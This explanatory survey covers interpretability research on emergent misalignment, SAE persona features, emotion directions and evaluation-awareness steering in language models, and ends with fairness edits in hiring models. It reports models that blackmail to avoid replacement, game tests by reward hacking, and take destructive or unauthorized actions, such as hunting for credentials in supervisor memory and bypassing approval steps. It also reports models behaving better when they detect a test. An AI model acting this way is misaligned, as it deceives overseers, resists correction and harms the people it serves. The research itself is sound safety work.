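Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. The original model had suggested freelancing and selling valuables. The retrained model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives this as an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

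A refusal responds to a dangerous request, but here the model gave a harmful response to an innocent one. Strengthening a single SAE feature can reproduce much of this shift toward harmful behavior in a model that was never trained on the bad advice. It is less clear whether the same feature causes the shift in models that were.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the work to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and personal finance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set.

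They then gave every model 44 open-ended prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the replies, marking them misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, and training on correct answers did not produce misalignment. In one comparison, eight models trained on wrong advice scored between 56% and 71%, and a model trained on insecure code scored 20%. Training on subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones.

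Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, even though it supplied only a score for each answer instead of thousands of bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues suggest that scores alone could change the model so broadly because the training draws on something the model already represents. Text from the internet contains many kinds of characters, some malicious. The model can fit the training data by writing as a character who gives bad advice, and such a character might also recommend robbing a bank.

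A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. But this difference may depend on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

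### The toxic persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model as it was before it became a chat assistant. They measured each feature's average strength on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 whose strength rose most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and shortlisted the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

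This left ten features. The most powerful ranked tenth originally, so nine features had risen more during fine-tuning but affected behavior less. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds to prompts meant to get around safety training by asking the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature.

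Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as high as the scores of the models trained on bad advice. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. This may be partly because the code model was much less misaligned to begin with.

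The feature's average strength had also risen more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the subjects. For the most useful features, activations on a single prompt were enough to tell the two groups apart.

This result doesn't show that the feature influenced the models' answers, because any lasting side effect of training on bad advice would separate the models equally well. The misaligned models in the comparison had also all learned from artificial datasets. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some of the models gave misaligned and often incoherent replies, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The feature therefore identifies one kind of misalignment but can miss others.

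Wang and colleagues got better evidence about the feature's role in training by steering the original GPT-4o with it and measuring how well the model predicted each training dataset. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Fine-tuning favors changes that improve predictions, so strengthening this feature is one way for a model to fit wrong advice. Other changes could also improve the predictions, and the test does not show how much of the improvement during fine-tuning came from this one.

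The steered model also behaved somewhat differently from the fine-tuned ones on a wider set of tests. Steering with the toxic persona feature caused no factual errors, while the models trained on bad advice made them in 61% to 92% of cases. The steered model recommended illegal acts in 54% of cases, compared with 83% to 96% for those models. Steering with one feature can therefore match the fine-tuned models' overall score while leaving out much of what they learned.

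### Other features that cause or prevent misalignment

The other nine features raised GPT-4o's misalignment score to between 6% and 43%. Several represent sarcasm or satire, and their directions overlap more than random directions do, but the features are distinct. Fine-tuning strengthened them in different combinations. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of faults seen in any fine-tuned model.

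Which feature looks most important also depends on which harmful behavior is tested. A feature for scathing reviews raised the overall misalignment score to only 6%. But it made GPT-4o prefer the less qualified of two job candidates in 77% of tests, while the toxic persona feature never had this effect.

Bad training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Dupre la Tour, 2025) examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activity had fallen most. Many of those that affected misalignment involved answering questions or giving practical advice. The feature whose activity fell furthest responds most strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Strengthening it brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%, and fewer than 1% of replies were incoherent.

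Weakening these features in the original model, by contrast, did little to make it misaligned. Turning down the assistant feature made its replies whimsical and abstract. Dupre la Tour therefore describes the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. So a feature can be very good at stopping a behavior even when its absence isn't enough to cause that behavior.

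It also complicates the case for the toxic persona feature. If strengthening an assistant feature removes nearly all the misalignment, then removing misalignment by changing a feature does not show that the feature caused it. The assistant feature may weaken the toxic persona in later layers, or may outweigh it.

### Choosing features by attribution

Ranking features by how much their activity changed can miss the ones that matter, because a feature can change a lot but have little effect on the output. It also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead ranked features by attribution, the gradient-based estimate of each feature's contribution to an output.

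Their first test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of its completions, each with a misaligned and an aligned reply to the same prompt. They then selected the 100 features that contributed most to the misaligned replies relative to the aligned ones. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and a separate aligned model.

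They steered with every feature on both lists, weakening it in the misaligned model and strengthening it in the aligned one. More features on the attribution list could change the amount of misalignment, in either direction, and the average change was larger. A second test, which used 148 pairs of completions, gave similar results for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

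The same feature came first on the attribution list in both tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the provocative feature. In ordinary text it responds to emotionally charged political argument, and it favors words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It also steered an aligned model toward misalignment and undesirable endorsement more strongly than any other feature on the lists, with reported increases of 53% and 40% respectively.

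The first figure must mean 53 percentage points, because the aligned model showed no misaligned behavior before steering and a relative increase from zero would be meaningless. The second figure is probably also in percentage points, since the two experiments used the same method and the earlier GPT-4o study explicitly measured such changes in absolute terms. But the baseline for undesirable endorsement is not given, so a relative increase is possible.

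The provocative feature seems to be different from the toxic persona feature, which favors words such as "killing" and "executions". The evidence for it is stronger in one respect, because it ranked first by attribution as well as by its effect when strengthened. Attribution estimates what contributed to replies the misaligned model produced without steering, though it is an approximation that can be badly wrong for individual features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing single out the provocative feature for its ability to cause the two faults, but many other features on the same lists could also reduce them.

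### Four open-weight models

The studies of GPT-4o used a closed model and an SAE that outsiders can't inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a matching copy on good advice from the same field. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates of about 17% to 35%, measured on 30 replies to each of eight questions.

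For each model, they took the features that had changed most and chose about 30 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Of the 126 features chosen, 25 caused coherent misalignment when strengthened in an aligned model. The largest effect came from a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 reached about 36%, compared with 28% from fine-tuning, and the strongest in Llama reached 25%, compared with at most 27%. In Qwen, the strongest feature reached only 16%, well below the rate from fine-tuning.

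Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect. In the three smaller models, the average random feature reached a misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, while the average chosen feature reached 2% to 5%. A feature's meaning therefore matters, but large effects are unusual even among features that sound relevant. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict its effect. Gemma 3's most powerful feature ranked only between 87th and 120th by that measure. This supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's reason for using attribution.

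Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kinds of text that might have produced these features. They measured the activity of 23 features on a million web documents, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The documents with the highest average activity often concerned villains, domination or coercive control. Many were blog posts, political opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on many subjects, so the relevant text does not have to be harmful itself.

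More training on these documents did not reliably bring out the models' misaligned personas, though it might be expected to if the models had learned those personas from the documents. When Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

The researchers had more success when a language model wrote a new question and answer based on each document. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent replies. Questions and answers based on random documents had a smaller effect. So the subject matter contributes to the effect, as does either the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text.

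Training on the unedited documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not make the models coherently misaligned. This suggests that a modest rise in such a feature is not enough to do so. The test was imperfect, because these models often wrote something resembling a web page instead of answering questions.

### Amplification and suppression

A feature that can cause a behavior may have little to do with what normally causes that behavior. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives a harmful reply whenever a certain score exceeds 2.5. A persona feature adds 4 to the score for each unit of its strength. Bad training raises this feature's strength from 0 to 0.1, which adds 0.4 to the score, and also raises ten other features that together add 3.0.

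| Condition | From persona feature | From other features | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmless |
| Original model, persona feature raised to 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Harmful |
| After bad training | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Harmful |
| After bad training, persona feature ablated | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Harmful |
| After bad training, persona feature pushed to −0.5 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Harmless |

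The persona feature can cause harmful replies by itself, and steering it far enough in the opposite direction stops them. But it accounts for only about 12% of the score after training, and ablating it doesn't change the reply. Strong steering in both directions shows that the later layers are sensitive to a feature, but measuring the feature's normal contribution requires returning it to its usual strength and leaving it there.

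The steering in these studies was strong. In their first round, Wang and colleagues used a push 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. Relative to activation length, this was at least eight times the size of the pushes in Khan and colleagues' sentiment experiments. The SAE for GPT-4o represents each activation with 64 active features. If these were equally strong and perpendicular, each would be about 0.125 times as long as their sum, so the push was probably well outside most features' normal range.

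Vetter and colleagues tested the same features in both directions, so the results can be compared. The table gives misalignment rates for some of these features at the best strength they found for each test. They generally limited incoherent replies to 10%, or to about the starting level in models that were already above 10%.

| Model and feature | Strengthened in an aligned model | Weakened in misaligned models (medical, legal, security) |
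|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no steering | 0% | 35%, 25%, 27% |
| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 5%, 16%, 6% |
| Gemma 3, advocacy of lethal force | 13% | 23%, 22%, 21% |
| Gemma 3, AI and space colonization | 4% | 4%, 9%, 7% |
| Gemma 2, no steering | 0% | 28%, 17%, 19% |
| Gemma 2, megalomaniacal declarations | 36% | Under 1% in all three |
| Gemma 2, prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 12%, 15%, 10% |

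Vetter and colleagues conclude that a feature's power to cause misalignment when strengthened does not predict how much misalignment is removed by weakening it. The harmful jailbreak persona was by far the most effective feature for making Gemma 3 misaligned, but weakening it still left the model trained on legal advice with a 16% misalignment rate. The feature for AI and space colonization could hardly cause misalignment, yet weakening it removed more misalignment on average than weakening the jailbreak persona did. In Gemma 2, two features caused almost the same amount of misalignment when strengthened, but weakening one removed much more than weakening the other.

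In the Gemma 2 model trained on medical advice, weakening the feature for megalomaniacal declarations removed 98% of the misaligned replies. Weakening a feature for rallying people to a cause removed 82%, and weakening one for secret operations removed 70%. These figures add up to 250%, so they can't be read as each feature's separate share of the behavior either.

This has several possible explanations. The features' directions may overlap, so that a push against one also weakens the others. The features may all feed into the same later signal, as the category-specific refusal features seem to do. Misaligned replies may require several features at once, so that losing any one feature prevents most of those replies. Or the pushes may be strong enough to override other influences, as in the last row of the invented example. Strengthening features linked to safety or the assistant role had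 similar effects in these models. In Llama, strengthening one such feature cut the misalignment rate from 23% to under 2%.

Ablation measures more directly what features normally contribute. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, chose ten features related to misalignment in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and ten in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. They then set each group of ten to zero in versions of those models trained on bad medical advice. This substantially reduced misalignment in both models but did not eliminate it, and their replies remained coherent. The remaining misalignment may depend on other features, other layers or information that the SAE failed to capture.

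The ten Llama features also became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, though by less. Fine-tuning on medical questions apparently strengthens them somewhat whether or not the advice is harmful. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found. But both studies used the same SAE, so this agreement does not show that another SAE would yield the same features.

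The toxic persona feature can also be more active than normal in a model that shows little or no misaligned behavior. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature became more active in models trained on data that was only 5% wrong, but those models scored 0% for misalignment. When the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level. Both results make sense if the feature is one of several influences whose combined effect must pass a threshold before misalignment appears.

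There is much stronger evidence that one feature can control misaligned behavior than that the behavior depends on one feature. The tests of single features all used steering, and the only test that set features to zero removed ten at once. A single feature may be pivotal for particular replies, especially when the model is close to the threshold, but these experiments do not establish that one is pivotal for misaligned behavior in general.

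Removing several dimensions at once has a much larger effect. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared a Qwen model's activations on the same text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences lay in much the same small subspace for four unrelated subjects, with four dimensions per subject. Removing this shared subspace from the activations throughout training on bad data lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies.

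This is strong evidence that the subspace matters during training, but the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which may be why the broad misalignment did not appear. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency. In the clearest test, about 97% of the signal re-formed inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared.

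## Do emotion and test-awareness directions change what an agent does?

An agent that runs an email account or edits a company's files can do harm that nobody asked for, and steering it along a single direction can change how often it does. Anthropic has shown this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with directions for emotions such as desperation and calm, and with directions that represent a situation as fictional or a test. In most of these experiments, steering changed how likely a harmful action was but did not fully determine whether it happened.

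### Directions for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character experiencing it, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Subtracting the average across all emotions from each emotion's average gives its difference-in-means direction.

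To limit influences unrelated to emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components *p* that accounted for half of their variance. They removed these from every emotion direction *v*:

*v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − … − (v·pₖ)pₖ*

The main findings held without this step. Most of the analyses use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

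Researchers disagree about whether the directions represent emotions or only the vocabulary that goes with them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the study with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a text, even on new topics and when the writer had to avoid naming it. A story about a desperate man can leave out the word "desperate" but still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Anthropic did not release its stories, so this tested the method on other texts.

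Another of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain by vocabulary, because the prompts differ only in the size of a dose. In each, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. As they became dangerous, the "afraid" direction grew more active just before the reply and the "calm" direction grew less active. The dispute also doesn't undermine the steering results, since a direction that represented only vocabulary could still change what a model does.

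The directions follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, including the emotions of other people in the conversation. Their activity during a reply correlated more strongly with their activity at the last token before the reply (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). They don't seem to track a lasting mood, so activity along "desperate" can rise and fall many times in a long task.

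### Choosing between tasks

To test whether the directions affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They presented every pair in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons, and measured the model's choice by the logit difference between the two answer letters. They then computed an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on pairwise contests, as in chess. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

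The activation of the "blissful" direction on an activity's description correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the activation of the "hostile" direction correlated with it at −0.74. The researchers then steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

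On the standard Elo scale, an activity in an even contest would win 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. These changes are large for activities that the model ranks about equally, but small compared with the whole range of ratings. If the fraud gained the average 212 points, it would still be 579 points below formatting tables and would win only about 3% of their contests.

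The researchers repeated the test with 35 emotion directions. The size of each direction's steering effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85). This is better evidence than the two extreme cases because it connects the directions' activity in the unsteered model with what they do when strengthened. However, the steering was strong, at half the length of an average activation and across several middle layers. The model also only stated a preference between two options and had no task to carry out afterward.

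### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. The company's emails show that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios.

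Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "calm" produced some extreme replies, including one in capital letters that described the choice as blackmail or death. Goel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they strengthened the desperation feature in Haiku 4.5.

Steering with other emotions also changed what the model did. A moderate push toward "anger" increased blackmail, as did steering away from "nervous". With a stronger push toward "anger", the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which was still harmful but destroyed the leverage that blackmail requires. The blackmail rate alone would not show this change in the type of harm.

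In the unsteered model, the "desperate" direction became active while the model read emails in which other people sounded desperate. It peaked later, as the model wrote about how little time remained and chose blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. This timing and the steering results make it likely that the direction contributes to blackmail in ordinary runs, but they do not show how many of the 22% would have avoided blackmail without it. The scenario is also contrived, and Anthropic reports that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

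The researchers found much the same pattern in reward hacking, which means meeting the literal test of success without doing the intended task. They gave the model programming problems whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within a time limit, and its correct solution was too slow. All the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, so the model submitted code that passed the tests but would fail on lists without that property.

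Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Across a set of similar problems, steering toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering toward "calm" reduced it. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model's reasoning filled with capitalized outbursts. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion. The text an agent writes may therefore not reveal an internal state that affects its actions.

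The Decoder reported that critics on social media accused Anthropic of treating technical functions as human experience. Anthropic says the results are not evidence that the model feels anything. The label "desperate" describes the stories that produced the direction, and the direction's effect on behavior has to be measured separately in each setting.

### When calm makes an agent more destructive

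In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the tests it ran before release, Anthropic found that steering an early version of the model with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more likely. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less likely, as did directions for being cautious, analytical or perfectionist.

These experiments used real work sessions inside Anthropic instead of an invented plot. The researchers looked for sessions where the coding agent had acted without permission in a way that was hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. They cut off each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

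The effect seems to come from changing how often the model reasons before it acts. The model was less likely to take a destructive step if it first wrote out some reasoning, apparently because the reasoning drew attention to the risk. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and reason, while steering toward negative emotions made it more likely to. Even without steering, activity along positive emotions was higher, and activity along negative ones lower, before destructive steps than at similar moments when the model paused to think.

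This result may differ from the one in Sonnet 4.5, where "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, because different things led to the harm. Cheating followed a buildup of pressure, which calm could relieve, whereas the destructive steps came from acting too readily, which calm could encourage. The emotion directions have not simply reversed their meaning in Mythos Preview, since activity along "desperate" also rose there as the model repeatedly failed a task, then fell when it gamed the test. Both the model and the tasks changed between the studies, so this explanation is a guess.

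The researchers reduced a harmful behavior in Mythos Preview both when they strengthened one SAE feature and when they weakened it. In the original session, a user asked the agent to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The agent didn't have the credentials to sign the change, so it searched for some in the memory of its supervising program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time.

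When the researchers weakened this feature, the agent did not consider searching the memory and continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also suppressed the search, but the agent often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and the fact that the action is bad. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately made the bad action more common, and strengthening it further led to refusal. Testing only one steering strength could therefore give the wrong impression of what such a feature does.

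### Signs of being tested

In any of these tests, the model may internally represent the scenario as a test, which is called evaluation awareness. It is verbalized if the model writes that the situation looks like a test, and unverbalized if researchers can find it only in the activations. If the model behaves well because of this awareness, the results will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

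Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that evaluated the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for the features involved. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the model early in its assistant training with the final version. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features whose activity increased the most responded to fake or fictional content, and others to machine-generated text or discussions of AI safety. On one set of tests, the researchers measured these features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

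To test whether such features affected behavior, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The main test used 100 invented situations where the model, acting as an agent, had a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment on a set of tests about sabotaging research and another about financial crimes.

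| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

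On the 100 invented temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. In one case, the model played an assistant that had been sharing a company's techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused at length, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model did not reason about the deletion at all, so steering may simply have impaired its judgment.

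Ten random SAE features, steered with equal strength, produced no misaligned actions. This rules out the simplest objection, that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The comparison is cleaner for the SAE features than for the directions from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied. The researchers chose the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the text coherent. The counts are small, and one misaligned action in 100 prompts changes the rate by a percentage point.

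### A change in the odds

Suppressing even the most effective of the 14 directions changed the outcome on fewer than one in ten of the invented temptations, and the model still behaved acceptably on the rest. This result may understate the role of test awareness as a whole, because suppressing one representation of being tested could leave others in place.

Zeros in such tables are also hard to interpret, because the same change in odds can look like control over a decision in one test and like no effect in another. Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of a misaligned action by five in every scenario. A rate of 22%, like the one in the blackmail experiment, would rise to about 59%. A rate of 0.1% would rise only to 0.5%, and a test with 100 prompts would then show no misaligned actions about 60% of the time.

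Anthropic's results for an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 fit this account. Before any suppression, that version misbehaved slightly more often than the later one. Suppressing the awareness directions also increased its misaligned actions by considerably more, in some cases past Claude Sonnet 4's rate. But under almost every direction it stopped mentioning tests altogether, so the more complete loss of awareness could explain some of the difference. Anthropic concludes that part of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness and part was independent of it.

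The researchers also checked how much the features explain when nobody intervenes. They ran the earlier version ten times on each of the 100 prompts and used the activity of four awareness features to predict its behavior. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explained only a small part of why the model misbehaved in one run and not in another.

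In longer conversations, where another model simulated the users and the environment, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had a broader effect. Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on private data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this broke the rules, and it kept a mine running at full output after learning that the mine was poisoning nearby villages. The strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. Most of the added misbehavior was passive compliance with harmful instructions or pressure, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

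These results could occur even if the model isn't deliberately behaving well for an audience. Anthropic notes that representing a situation as a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. The directions could also combine test-awareness with something else that encourages good behavior, which Anthropic considered unlikely but could not rule out.

### Weaker effects in later models

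In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions built from larger sets of prompt pairs. The pairs contrasted an agent that recognizes a test with one that does not, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that does not. Suppressing these directions moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly helping people with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

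The evidence became less clear in June 2026 with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The researchers again suppressed three directions, this time in 200 scenarios chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. Only suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed both reduced the model's talk of tests and increased its misbehavior. Suppressing the direction for being tested rather than having a conversation had no effect they could distinguish from noise.

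For comparison, they used five directions from prompt pairs unrelated to safety, such as one sentence about a train arriving and another about it leaving. Some of these changed misbehavior about as much as the most effective awareness direction did. This seriously weakens the claim that awareness itself caused the change, although the unrelated directions did not consistently alter how often the model mentioned tests. The system card also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that steering along the direction for tests and conversations may also make a model friendlier and more conversational.

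The pushes differed in strength, so it is hard to say whether test-awareness matters less in newer models. They were 0.1 times the length of a typical middle-layer activation in Mythos Preview and 0.01 times in Mythos 5, so a weaker effect in Mythos 5 may only reflect a weaker push. The researchers pushed at every layer in both models, so the pushes accumulate and neither figure is directly comparable with a push at a single layer.

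In the transcripts where suppressing the direction had the largest effects, Mythos 5 often identified a relevant problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. It also became more willing to accept authorization claims it could not verify and to bypass steps that needed approval. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

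Evaluation awareness is also difficult to measure. Anthropic compared probes based on the three directions with the model's own ratings of how likely a transcript was to be a test. It also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short written description and sometimes invents details. Each measure distinguished tests from real use, but the measures correlated only weakly with each other. There may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or some of the measures may be poor.

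A related signal, grader awareness, represents that the model's work will be scored during training. The researchers suppressed it in a different version of Mythos 5 on programming tasks where the model had an incentive to please its grader. The model then hedged less over minor decisions and made fewer remarks about its own good conduct. Its solutions stayed largely the same, and the researchers saw no large increase in misbehavior. Rewriting the tasks to look more like real work also reduced both habits, but it lowered measured grader awareness only modestly. Other cues in the tasks must therefore also influence those habits.

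Finally, a model can represent a situation as a test and still misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which the written readouts indicated that the model regarded the situation as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied or, in other transcripts, took an unauthorized action. The researchers drew these cases mostly from an early version of the model, and from transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often this happens.

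## Do decisions about patients and job applicants rest on a few features?

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited two directions in each layer of four open-weight models, one for race and one for gender, which removed most of the models' bias in choosing job candidates. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the same edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. A few directions therefore seem to account for much of the bias in these decisions, but not for the decisions themselves. In medicine, features for race have strong effects on simple tasks but weak effects on realistic ones.

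### Bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates based on 111 real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a simple test, the warnings kept gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates to about 2 percentage points or less.

The gaps grew when the prompt also described a real company, such as Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The bias consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or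 gender.

Karvonen and Marks computed difference-in-means directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. They rescaled each direction to account for how much each number in the activation normally varies. They set every activation's component along the direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which is a variant of mean ablation. Setting the component to zero instead worked in two models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

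With the midpoint edit at every token and layer, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B and 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B's score fell further, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

The edit also reduced bias on résumés that had no names but listed an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. These colleges differ in more than race, but the directions used in the edit came from other data, so the reduction in bias suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

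Nguyen and Tan (2025) needed a much larger edit in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B make college admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. They then searched for a subspace in which swapping two applicants' activations would change the decision just as swapping their names did. The subspaces that reduced bias most effectively had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072.

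Nguyen and Tan measured bias by how much decisions varied with race when qualifications stayed the same. Replacing each applicant's activation within the subspace with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. Editing the subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when they presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit lowered the acceptance rate by 37 points, so Gemma rejected almost everyone.

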